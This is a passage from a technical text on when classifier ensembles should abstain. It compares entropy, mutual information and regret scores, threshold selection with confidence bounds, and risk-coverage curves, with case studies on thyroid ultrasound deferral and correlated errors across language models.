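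These limits show where an entropy threshold agrees with Chow's rule. Under that rule, the ensemble always predicts when the entropy is below h(c) and always abstains when it is above h(c) + c log₂(K − 1). Between the limits, the entropy alone doesn't determine the right decision. The table gives the limits in bits.

| Cost of abstaining | Always predict below | Always abstain above: 3 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
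|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 0.336 | 0.445 | 0.785 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.569 | 0.786 | 1.465 |
| 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.922 | 1.356 | 2.715 |

With two classes, log₂(K − 1) is 0 and the limits coincide. With three classes, the range between them is fairly narrow when c is small, so thresholding total entropy does little harm. With a thousand classes, the range is wide. A cautious user can set the threshold at h(c) for any number of classes. The ensemble will then never predict where Chow's rule would abstain, but it may abstain much too often. At c = 0.2, it would refuse the input with a top probability of 0.9, where the estimated error is only half of c.

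There is also a simpler bound, that the error is at most half the entropy in bits. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, credit it to Baladová, to Chu and Chueh, and to Hellman and Raviv. We can derive it in two steps:

1. If e is at most one half, H(p̄) is at least h(e). Because h is concave, with h(0) = 0 and h(1/2) = 1, it lies above the straight line 2e.
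2. If e is greater than one half, we use the fact that entropy is the average of −log₂ pₖ. None of these values is below −log₂(1 − e), so the average isn't either, and −log₂(1 − e) is greater than 2e in this range.

The inequality in the second step holds for every e, and it gives another bound that Sason and Verdú list, e ≤ 1 − 2^(−H). This bound is tighter than e ≤ H/2 when the entropy is above 1 bit. At 2 bits, for example, it limits the error to 0.75, while H/2 is 1, which excludes no error rate.

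For a single input with low entropy, the first bound is loose. At 0.5 bits it allows an error of 0.25, but h(e) ≤ 0.5 limits the error to 0.11. For averages, though, the first bound can't be improved. If half of the inputs are certain and the other half are like B, the average entropy is 0.5 bits and the average error is exactly 0.25. So an average entropy over the inputs an ensemble keeps is weaker evidence of safety than the same entropy on each input.

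### When entropy is exactly the right score

Some classifiers pass on their probabilities instead of naming a class, for instance to a program that combines them with other evidence. If log loss measures the quality of these probabilities, total entropy is the score to use. If labels follow the averaged prediction p̄, the lowest possible expected loss is H(p̄), and predicting p̄ achieves it. By the same reasoning as for Chow's rule, the ensemble should abstain when total entropy exceeds the penalty for abstaining, now measured in bits.

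Under log loss, the input with a thousand classes is worse than the even choice between two classes. In one case out of ten, the label is a class with a probability of about 0.0001, which gives a loss of 13.3 bits. These cases contribute 1.33 of the 1.47 bits of expected loss, while the even choice always has a loss of 1 bit. Entropy therefore ranks the two inputs correctly for someone who needs good probabilities, but not for someone who only needs the right class.

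The calculation assumes that the ensemble's probabilities are correct. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) instead states Chow's rule for log loss using the true class probabilities. The expected loss then includes the divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's prediction, which total entropy leaves out.

### Abstaining on regret

Under Chow's rule, an ensemble refuses inputs that nobody could predict well. If a coin is known to be fair, the estimated error is always 0.5, so with c = 0.3 the ensemble refuses every toss. Refusing makes sense if someone can look at the coin after it lands, but it is pointless if the refused cases go to an expert who also has to guess.

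Franc and Paplhám (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose to abstain on regret instead, which is the expected loss of a prediction minus that of the best prediction possible with the true class probabilities. Abstaining has a fixed cost δ. Their theorem gives the best rule for a Bayesian learner:

1. Draw a model from the posterior and treat it as the truth. If the learner predicts, it pays its own loss minus the loss of the best prediction under that model. If it abstains, it pays δ.
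2. The loss of the best prediction doesn't depend on what the learner predicts. So when the learner does predict, it should make the same prediction as before, the one with the lowest expected loss.
3. At each input, predicting then costs the expected regret and abstaining costs δ. The learner should abstain when the expected regret exceeds δ.

We can also see a threshold of δ on the ensemble's regret as Chow's rule with a different penalty for abstaining. Suppose refused inputs go to an expert who knows the true class probabilities and charges a fee of δ. Even the expert's best possible prediction has an unavoidable expected loss, so the penalty for a referral is δ plus that loss. A referral is worthwhile only if the ensemble's expected loss is higher than this sum, which means that its regret, the difference between its expected loss and the expert's, is higher than δ.

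At B, an expert who knew which member was right would still be wrong 45% of the time. With a fee of 0.1, the expected loss from a referral would be 0.55, compared with 0.5 from a guess. At C, the expert would be wrong only 1% of the time, so the expected loss from a referral would be 0.11, compared with 0.5 from a guess. The regret rule therefore refers C but not B, while Chow's rule treats them the same.

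The score again depends on the loss. Under log loss, the expected regret is the mutual information, as we found earlier, so mutual information has a precise role in abstention. If a wrong class costs 1, the expected regret is

(average of the members' top probabilities) − (top probability of the averaged prediction).

If member m is right, the lowest possible error is 1 minus m's top probability. Subtracting the average of these minimum errors from the estimated error gives the formula. This equals the gain described earlier, which is how much knowing which member is right reduces the error in naming the class. The table compares the four scores, with the two for naming a class on the left and the two for log loss on the right.

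| Input | Estimated error | Regret in naming the class | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.425 | 0 | 0.984 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.007 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.490 | 1 | 0.919 |
| D | 0.280 | 0.050 | 0.855 | 0.319 |

The regret in naming the class comes from the members that choose a different class from the ensemble. Each adds the difference between its probability for its own choice and its probability for the ensemble's choice, divided by M. At D, the ensemble chooses class 1, but two members give class 0 a probability of 0.55 and class 1 a probability of 0.45, so the regret is (0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.05. If the vote is unanimous, the regret and the vote entropy are both zero, no matter how much the members' probabilities vary.

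Mutual information can rank inputs quite differently. If two members predict 0.60 and two predict 0.99, mutual information is 0.206 bits, almost thirty times as high as at B. But all four members choose class 1, so knowing which member is right wouldn't change the answer, and the regret in naming the class is zero. At B, knowing which member is right would change the answer half of the time. An ensemble that only has to name a class would waste referrals if it thresholded mutual information.

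A low value of either regret score does not guarantee a low error rate. If all members correctly give a fair coin equal odds of heads and tails, mutual information and the regret in naming the class are both 0, but half of the predictions will still be wrong. High mutual information does imply a high estimated error, because total entropy is at least as large as mutual information. With two classes, the 0.919 bits of mutual information at C imply an estimated error of at least one third.

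Franc and Paplhám tested the regret rule on simulated data, where a learner fits a cubic curve to noisy points and can compute the exact posterior. The rule had the lowest true regret on accepted inputs for every size of training set, averaged over all levels of coverage and 3,000 trials. With few training points, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. The experiment confirms the theorem, but we can't tell from it whether the rule works for real classifiers, because the learner knew the noise level and the right family of curves, and the rule is by design the best one for the quantity they measured.

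### Limits on risk and regret together

An engineer may want to keep the overall error rate low and also avoid errors that a better model wouldn't make. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) proves which score is best for this purpose. At each input, let A be the expected loss of the best possible prediction and E the regret of the actual prediction, both computed from the true class probabilities. The expected loss, or risk, of the actual prediction is then T = A + E. We want to keep as many inputs as possible while the average risk of the kept inputs is at most r and their average regret is at most γ.

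1. Suppose the best selection keeps a share ρ of the inputs. Averaged over all inputs, with refused ones counted as 0, its risk is at most rρ and its regret is at most γρ. No other selection within these two limits can keep more inputs. If one did, its averages over the kept inputs would also be below r and γ, and it would have been the better selection.
2. These limits are linear in the choice of inputs, so we can use Lagrange multipliers, which work like prices. With a price ν for risk and μ for regret, keeping an input gains 1 unit of coverage and costs νT + μE.
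3. Because T = A + E, the cost is νA + (ν + μ)E. The best selection keeps the inputs where this is less than 1.
4. Dividing by 2ν + μ makes the weights add up to 1. The score is then (1 − λ)A + λE, where λ = (ν + μ)/(2ν + μ).

The weights on the two averages can't be negative, so λ is always between 1/2 and 1. At 1/2 the aleatoric and epistemic parts count equally, which gives Chow's rule, and at 1 only the epistemic part, the regret, counts. The aleatoric part never counts more than the epistemic part, because regret adds to both averages and unavoidable loss adds only to the first. An engineer with these aims therefore has no reason to threshold average member entropy by itself.

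Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the choice with two images. The first is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the classifier predicts those probabilities. Under log loss, A is 1 bit and E is 0. The second is certainly a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.86 bits. Chow's rule refuses the first image before the second, and the regret rule does the opposite. The order switches when λ is about 0.54, so even a mild limit on regret can change which inputs to refuse.

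The theorem assumes that few inputs have exactly the same score. This assumption fails when the classifier outputs only a class, since the regret is zero wherever it outputs the right class, and the best selection may then have to keep a random share of the tied inputs. A more serious problem is that the theorem uses the true values of A and E. An ensemble has only estimates of these, and we have seen how unreliable its split between A and E can be.

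### Fourteen methods and repeated human labels

Measuring true regret requires the true class probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues approximate them using data sets in which several people labelled each image, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 test images. If 45 of 50 people choose "cat", they take the true probability of "cat" to be 0.9. If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, its regret is 0.42 bits under log loss, but zero if it only has to name the class, because "cat" is still its top choice.

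They also used eight smaller image collections, covering subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, a set of faces whose ages people guessed. The human labels are only a proxy for the truth, because people can make the same mistake and a few labels give only a rough estimate of the probabilities.

On each data set, they tested at least fourteen methods, including deep ensembles of five networks and Monte Carlo dropout. They scored every image by each method's epistemic estimate, then checked how well this score worked for various tasks. For abstention, they measured how well the score ordered the images by true risk and by true regret. Unless stated otherwise, the results here are for log loss, or for the error in years on APPA-REAL.

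Methods that ordered images well by regret also tended to order them well by risk. The rank correlation between the two rankings of methods was 0.96 on CIFAR-10H and 0.92 on APPA-REAL. Its median across the image collections was 0.81, excluding three where the regret ranking varied too much between training runs. The regret ranking correlated much less with rankings on other tasks. On CIFAR-10H, its correlation with the ranking by detection of unfamiliar images was 0.18 for images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. Its correlation with the ranking by active learning was also 0.18.

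DDU, which detects unfamiliar images by how unusual a network's internal representation of them is, was the best detector on average over the eight collections, with an AUROC of 0.921. But it ranked fourteenth out of fifteen at ordering images by regret, so an engineer who chose it for its detection results would have a poor score for deciding when to abstain.

Risk and regret agree closely partly because of the data. When networks train on one label per image, much of their risk is regret, so ranking the images by either one gives nearly the same order. Training on the full distribution of human labels reduces the regret but leaves the unavoidable part of the risk. The table shows some of the results, with medians over the methods in the first two columns of numbers.

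| Data set and training labels | Regret as a share of risk | Correlation of risk and regret over images | Correlation of the two method rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, one per image | 69% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Treeversity#6, one per image | 59% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Treeversity#6, all annotators | 23% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Treeversity#1, all annotators | 56% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Pig, all annotators | 34% | 0.50 | 0.81 |

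Treeversity#6, one of the collections of tree images, is the clearest exception. The two rankings of methods were almost identical with one label per image, but nearly unrelated with all the annotators' labels. This is unlikely to be chance, because the regret rankings from different training runs still had a correlation of 0.82. But the pattern is not consistent across datasets. On Pig, risk and regret order the images just as differently as on Treeversity#6, yet the rankings of methods agree well. On Treeversity#1, the rankings of methods agree less well even though risk and regret order the images more similarly. These correlations are rough because they are based on only fifteen methods.

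The results also bear on Mucsányi and colleagues' finding that aleatoric and epistemic estimates rank images similarly. On CIFAR-10H, the true values of A and E had a rank correlation of 0.87, so highly correlated estimates may be accurate.

By the theorem, a method with good separate estimates of A and E could handle any pair of limits on risk and regret by changing the weights in their sum. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method was from the best possible combinations of coverage, risk and regret, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is a random order. Separate estimates should help most on Pig and Treeversity#6, where risk and regret differ. For the median method, the best weighted sum came only 4% closer to the optimum than the best single score on Pig and 9% closer on Treeversity#6, leaving distances of 0.40 and 0.28. Even these small gains are optimistic, because they chose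 the weights on the test images.

Total uncertainty was also competitive at the task for which the epistemic score is optimal in theory. The next table shows the results for the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10H, with 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. The epistemic and total scores are mutual information and total entropy for log loss, and expected regret and the estimated error from Chow's rule for naming the class.

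| Task | Epistemic score | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, log loss | 0.495 | 0.461 |
| Regret, log loss | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Risk, naming the class | 0.616 | 0.275 |
| Regret, naming the class | 0.347 | 0.066 |

For both losses, each of the fourteen methods' total scores ordered the images by regret at least as well as its epistemic score did. This doesn't contradict Franc and Paplhám's theorem, which is about the exact posterior. The result is also less surprising on CIFAR-10H than it would be elsewhere, because risk and regret are so closely related there that including the aleatoric part does little harm.

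The large gap for naming the class probably comes from ties in the epistemic score. The ensemble's top class matched the most common human label on 96% of the images, so its five networks presumably agreed on most of them. Wherever they agree, the epistemic score is zero, whether the prediction is safe or a shared mistake. The estimated error still varies among these images, and the networks tend to be less confident where they are wrong.

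## Setting the threshold from data, and where its guarantee ends

A threshold calculated from costs, as in Chow's rule, works only if the averaged prediction is calibrated. Suppose abstaining costs 0.2 and an error costs 1, so that the ensemble should predict whenever its top probability is above 0.8. If its predictions with a top probability of 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, each costs 0.25 on average, which is more than the cost of abstaining. With two classes, the equivalent entropy threshold has the same problem. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, warn that abstaining on low confidence may fail because calibration often doesn't hold.

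Calibration also holds only on average. An ensemble might give a top probability of 0.85 to easy inputs, where it is always right, and to equally many hard ones, where it is right 70% of the time. It is then calibrated at 0.85, and Chow's rule accepts all of these inputs, although it should refuse the hard ones. No threshold on the top probability can separate the two groups.

We could use held-out labels to recalibrate the averaged prediction and then apply the rule. We can also use them to choose the threshold directly, in which case the score only has to rank the inputs and doesn't have to be a probability.

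### From held-out labels to a threshold

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes such a procedure for a single trained network, and it works unchanged for an ensemble. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general version. The user sets a target error rate r on accepted inputs and a small allowed probability ε that the procedure fails. The held-out inputs must not be used to train the members or fit a temperature.

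1. List J candidate thresholds before looking at the held-out labels. For example, they could be the scores that would accept 50%, 60% and so on of some earlier unlabelled inputs.
2. Rank the held-out inputs by score. For each candidate, count the accepted inputs, n, and the wrong predictions among them, w.
3. The observed error w/n may be low by luck, so calculate an upper bound b for the true error. This is the error rate at which w or fewer mistakes in n predictions would have a probability of only ε/J:

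   Σᵢ₌₀ʷ C(n, i) bⁱ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = ε/J.

4. Among the candidates whose bound is at most r, choose the one with the highest coverage. If there are none, the data don't support any threshold for this target.

We divide ε by J to correct for the search: when we pick a threshold that looks good among many, its measured error tends to be low partly by chance. Each bound is below the true error with probability at most ε/J, so the probability that any of the J bounds is too low is at most ε. The guarantee therefore holds however we choose among the thresholds. *SIFT* (2026) states the guarantee in this form and suggests the Clopper-Pearson limit used in step 3.

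Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, so their J is only about log₂ of the number of held-out inputs. However, their proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, while the search picks each one based on the errors at the previous one. Listing the candidate thresholds beforehand avoids this gap.

In an example with invented counts, an ensemble makes 70 errors on 1,000 held-out inputs. The target is 5%, ε is 10%, and there are five candidates, so each corrected bound has 98% confidence.

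| Accepted | Errors | Observed error | Bound, corrected for five candidates | Bound, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 600 | 14 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 700 | 22 | 3.1% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 800 | 30 | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 900 | 43 | 4.8% | 6.5% | 5.8% |

Someone who trusts the observed error would accept 90% of inputs, but the corrected bound allows only 70%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a less conservative correction called fixed-sequence testing. It tests the candidate thresholds in an order chosen in advance, here from the lowest coverage up, tests each at the full level ε, and stops at the first failure. To approve any bad threshold, the procedure would first have to approve the earliest bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most ε. In the example, the threshold for 90% coverage fails, so the procedure accepts 80% of inputs.

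Strict targets require many labels, however good the score is. If there are no errors among n accepted inputs, the uncorrected bound is 1 − ε^(1/n). For ε = 10%, getting the bound below 1% takes 230 accepted inputs with no errors, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,302.

With enough labels, the procedure can keep the error below the target but close to it. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to set the threshold and about 5,000 others to check it, with the network's top probability as the score and a failure probability of only 0.1%. For a target error of 1%, the error on the second set was 0.92% at 79% coverage. For a target of 2%, it was 1.49% at 85% coverage, and for 5%, it was 4.86% at 96% coverage.

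*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses the simpler rule of choosing the lowest confidence threshold that meets the target on the held-out data. It derives a guarantee from how little the chosen threshold moves when the data change slightly.

### What the guarantee promises

The bound depends only on how many inputs the ensemble accepts and how many of those it gets wrong, so it holds for any score, even a random number. With a poor score, however, the ensemble has to accept fewer inputs to meet the target. If the ensemble in the example refused inputs at random, its error would be about 7% at every coverage, and no threshold would meet the target. Vote entropy has a different drawback, which is that it takes so few values that the coverage can change only in large jumps.

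The guarantee applies to the average error rate over all accepted inputs. At 70% coverage in the example, the last 100 inputs accepted have an error rate of 8%, above the 5% target. The average is lower because the first 500 contain few errors. A low average can also hide a high error rate in a small group of patients. Guaranteeing a limit for that group requires counting its errors separately and collecting enough labels for it.

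The third condition is that the new inputs and the held-out ones are independent draws from the same distribution. If they are not, the guarantee does not hold.

### Risk-coverage curves

Researchers compare scores without fixing a target by plotting the error on accepted inputs against coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the usual trade-off, in which refusing more inputs lowers the error on the rest. The error can rise if the score ranks inputs poorly. The table shows the error as the ensemble accepts more of the inputs A to D, starting with the lowest score. It assumes that the four occur equally often and that their estimated errors are correct.

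| Score | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 0.280 | 0.353 | 0.402 | 0.426 | 0.365 |
| Mutual information | 0.425 | 0.463 | 0.402 | 0.426 | 0.429 |

Mutual information accepts A and B before D, although D has the lowest error. Going from 50% to 75% coverage therefore lowers the error.

The average in the last column is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites it as an average loss with a weight for each input. The weight is −ln u, where u is the share of all inputs with at least as high a confidence, because the input's loss counts at every coverage above u and is divided by that coverage each time. An error among the most confident 1% of inputs has a weight of at least 4.6, while one in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69.

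*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that a few confident errors have too much influence on the AURC. It proposes dividing the accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. The area under this curve, the AUGRC, gives an error a weight of 1 − u, so the two errors above weigh about 0.99 and 0.5. For an ensemble with accuracy a, it equals

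(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where the AUROC is that of the score for detecting errors.

The formula also shows that higher accuracy can make up for a score with a lower AUROC. An ensemble with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.70 has an AUGRC of 0.0155, which is better than the 0.0185 of one with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85. To compare scores fairly, we should calculate them all from the same ensemble.

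A perfect score would let the ensemble in the invented example accept 930 inputs without an error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proves that, apart from sampling error, the distance from this ideal is at most the sum of three terms. These terms come from label noise, the classifier's approximation error, and ranking mistakes, and a better score can reduce only the ranking term.

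### Deferring thyroid scans to a radiologist

In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (July 2026), Sadib, Mukit and colleagues used mutual information to decide when an ensemble should defer to a doctor. They trained the networks to tell benign from malignant nodules (lumps) in the thyroid gland. Their main data set, TN5000, has 5,000 ultrasound images, 71.5% of them malignant. They repeated the whole experiment five times and tested on a different 1,000 images each time. Of the other 4,000 images, they used 3,000 for training, 400 to decide when to stop training, 200 for calibration and 400 to choose the thresholds.

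Each ensemble had five networks of the same design with different random seeds. Sadib and colleagues calibrated each member separately by rescaling and shifting its two logits. An image then had to pass two checks:

- If its mutual information was above a threshold, it went to a radiologist. They set this threshold so that 80% of the 400 threshold images passed.
- If it passed, a low averaged probability of malignancy led to a suggestion of no biopsy and a high one to a recommendation of biopsy. Images in between also went to a radiologist.

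The two probability cut-offs were chosen so that, on the images used to set them, at least 98% of the "no biopsy" suggestions and at least 95% of the biopsy recommendations were right.

Of the test images, 31.1% went to a radiologist, 60.0% got a biopsy recommendation and 8.9% got a suggestion of no biopsy. The no-biopsy group contained only 14 of the 3,574 malignant images, but it had just 443 images, so 96.8% of its suggestions were right, short of the 98% target.

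The shortfall is unsurprising, because they chose the cut-offs from the observed errors without a confidence bound. To certify 98% with ε = 10%, they would have needed 114 "no biopsy" images, all classified correctly, even without correcting for the search. At the rate in the test data, only about 35 of the 400 threshold images would fall into this group, so the lower cut-off varied between 0.010 and 0.378 across the five repetitions.

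Sadib and colleagues also tried scoring images for the first check by the variance of the members' probabilities and by the top probability. With two classes, the top probability ranks images exactly as total entropy does.

| Score | AURC | Sent to a radiologist | Malignant images with "no biopsy" | "No biopsy" suggestions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.0450 | 31.1% | 0.39% | 97.8% |
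| Variance | 0.0362 | 30.0% | 0.22% | 98.6% |
| Top probability | 0.0310 | 32.3% | 0.14% | 98.9% |

The last column averages the five repetitions, so its first value differs slightly from the 96.8% for all the images together. The differences in AURC are much larger than chance would explain. The differences in the other columns are less certain because they depend on only a few malignant images. A single network's top probability had an average AURC of 0.0324, so it also ranked errors better than the mutual information of five networks.

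Mutual information does badly here partly because it misses images like B, where all members are unsure. The thresholds for the first check were between 0.0065 and 0.0111 nats. The mutual information at B is 0.0050 nats, so B would pass the first check every time, and only the second would stop it.

Another likely cause of the gap between mutual information and variance is that mutual information gives the same variance more weight when one class is improbable. A given variance counts more than five times as much at an averaged probability of 0.95 as at 0.5, so the ensemble rejects some confident predictions, which are usually right, before less confident ones.

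### The same thresholds on other images

Sadib and colleagues then trained a new ensemble on TN5000, fixed all its thresholds, and applied it to 614 images from TN3K, a data set from a different source. Only 38.4% of these images were malignant. The ensemble's AUROC for telling malignant from benign fell from 0.938 to 0.787. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

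The threshold planned for this test was stricter and was expected to let half of the images pass the first check. Only 20.5% passed, so the members disagreed more on the new images. A radiologist received 83.7% of the images. Six images got a suggestion of no biopsy, and all six were benign. But only 76.6% of the 94 biopsy recommendations were right, far below the target of 95%. With the threshold from the main experiment, 62.4% of biopsy recommendations were right.

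Part of this drop comes from TN3K's smaller share of malignant images. When fewer images are malignant, a larger share of the recommendations will be false alarms, even if the ensemble treats each kind of image as before. In the main experiment, 79.8% of malignant images and 10.4% of benign ones got a biopsy recommendation. At TN3K's share of malignant images, those rates would make about 83% of the recommendations correct. The smaller share therefore explains the drop from 95% to 83%, and the remaining drop to 62% must come from the images or the way the researchers prepared them.

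A confidence bound would not have helped, because it would have applied only to new images from the TN5000 source. But the high refusal rate was a useful warning that required no labels. If a threshold is expected to pass half of the inputs and passes only a fifth, the inputs have changed.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a similar drop for images from inside the digestive tract, where the AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.723 when the image acquisition method changed. Total entropy from an ensemble gave a better trade-off between accuracy and coverage than the members' variance or a single network's top probability, though the gain over the single network was small. With the changed method, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 0.786 for the ensemble's total entropy and 0.779 for the single network. With the usual method, the areas were 0.996 and 0.994.

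### Which score to use for abstention

Top probability also did better than mutual information on a task with many classes. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares the two on CIFAR-100, using four independently fine-tuned networks and a single run. When the ensemble refused 30% of the images, its accuracy on the rest was 97.1% with top probability and 95.4% with mutual information. The AURC was 0.028 and 0.034, respectively.

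The order changes when the aim is to detect unfamiliar images. At telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, the same ensemble had an AUROC of 0.825 with mutual information and 0.819 with total entropy. A second ensemble, whose members shared most of their weights, did better with total entropy (0.839 against 0.827). Its average mutual information on familiar images was 0.007, against 0.110 for the independent networks, yet the two ensembles were about equally good at refusing images they would have misclassified. This is another reason not to copy a threshold from one kind of ensemble to another.

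In an older experiment on ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared a single network's top probability with the variance across Monte Carlo dropout passes. At 60% coverage, the error was 10% with top probability and more than 20% with the variance. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two scores performed nearly equally well.

An ensemble can make abstention worse. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a medical model that answers questions about images, including chest X-rays. With an error target of 5%, the entropy of a single prediction let the model answer 88.5% of the questions, while the ensemble could answer only 23.8%. The ensemble's members did disagree, with an average mutual information of 0.057 nats, but its score was worse at finding errors than the entropy of a single prediction (AUROC of 0.751 against 0.862). Ten dropout passes had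 practically no mutual information and gave about the same result as one ordinary pass.

These results agree with those of Paplhám and colleagues, who found that total-uncertainty scores ranked images at least as well as epistemic ones. Top probability is the sensible first choice for deciding when to abstain on familiar inputs, and a disagreement score should replace it only if it does better on held-out data.

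The choice between disagreement scores can matter much less than it did for thyroid images. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), mutual information and the standard deviation of the members' probabilities ranked the test samples very similarly, with Kendall rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.98.

### When all members make the same mistake

Suppose all four members give class 1 a probability of 0.99, but the label is class 0. Because the members agree exactly, vote entropy, mutual information, pairwise divergence, variance and the regret in naming the class are all 0. Total entropy and average member entropy are both 0.081 bits. If the members instead give class 1 a probability of 0.999, total entropy falls to 0.011 bits.

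Changing the formula can't fix this, because these scores all depend only on the members' predictions, and those predictions are the same as on an input that the ensemble classifies correctly. To refuse the mistake, the ensemble would also have to refuse every correctly classified input on which its members make the same predictions.

Held-out labels do show how common such mistakes are, and these mistakes limit how low the risk-coverage curve can go. If 2% of the most confident, unanimous predictions are wrong, no threshold on these scores can bring the error on accepted inputs much below 2%. The procedure will correctly report that it can't meet a target of 1%, but it can't identify which predictions are wrong.

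The best measurements of shared mistakes come from language models answering multiple-choice questions, where each model acts as a classifier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions that each had three wrong options, the rate was 60%, compared with one third for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, so an ensemble of the two would act much like a single model.

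Random choice underestimates how often unrelated models would choose the same wrong option, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. For abstention, a vote in which models agree on a wrong answer is equally misleading whatever the reason for the agreement. More worryingly, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more of their errors in common, even after accounting for shared developers and similar designs.

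*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the share of answer pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all pairs in which at least one answer is wrong. Unlike the rate of agreement when both models are wrong, this measure takes into account how often a shared mistake occurs.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each also tended to repeat it when sampled again, so semantic entropy would have been low too. However, there were only 12 such cases, and the models did not choose the same wrong option significantly more often than their general preferences among the options would predict.

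A larger ensemble is less likely to be unanimously wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper concludes that voting doesn't help when models fail together. The results are more encouraging for abstention. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 can have made the same mistake on at most 1.6%. The majority was wrong on 15.7%, so at least one model disagreed in about nine out of ten of its errors. Vote entropy was above zero on those questions, but it would also have been above zero on many that the majority got right.

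### More varied members

The obvious remedy is to choose members that are less alike, and at a minimum ones that don't share most of their layers. Hofman and colleagues tested how well ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 detected images from five other data sets. Mutual information had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95 with independent networks, but between 0.49 and 0.50, no better than guessing, when members shared the first part of the network. The ensembles with shared layers also had about twice the AURC for abstention based on total entropy.

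A test with a robot's motion model supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) replaced five outputs on a shared network with five separate networks, and the ratio of error to spread improved by a factor of two. But the separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. At equal size, the ratio improved by a factor of 1.8, but the comparison could not reliably establish an improvement that small.

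Independent training doesn't remove errors that come from the data or the task. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* warns that separately trained members can still converge to similar solutions and give narrow uncertainty estimates around a wrong prediction. Using language models from different companies may not help much. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. On the second, the difference was 7 points. On the first leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in a single model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement.

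Another approach is to ask questions for which the shared error cancels. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied ensembles of language models that simulate the responses of people in different countries. The models shared 58% of their error variance, and 65% of this shared part was the same for every country. Disagreement was better at flagging errors in the estimated differences between groups than errors in their estimated levels, presumably because a constant error drops out of a difference. For the differences, it had an AUROC of 0.87 with all the models and 0.88 with only one from each family, so including more models from the same family did not help.

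### Separate checks

A separate threshold can be used to screen out inputs that look unlike the training data. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined a detector for unfamiliar images with a CIFAR-10 classifier that returns a set of possible classes. Using 8,000 held-out images, they chose the two thresholds together so that the detector would refuse at most 5% of familiar images and the set would miss the true class at most 1% of the time. The detector caught more than 99% of a sample of shrunken ImageNet photographs, but the guarantee doesn't cover this detection rate because the held-out set contained only familiar images. The detector could miss other kinds of unfamiliar images much more often.

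Mutual information is a reasonable candidate for this second check, even where it is a poor choice for the first. Toure and Stephens trained an ensemble of five networks on adult intensive-care patients and tested whether its scores could pick out newborns. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for top probability. Distance-based detectors such as DDU take less compute because they need only one network. Gillis and Trappenberg place them among the best at this task, although they consider independently trained full networks the strongest source of uncertainty estimates overall.

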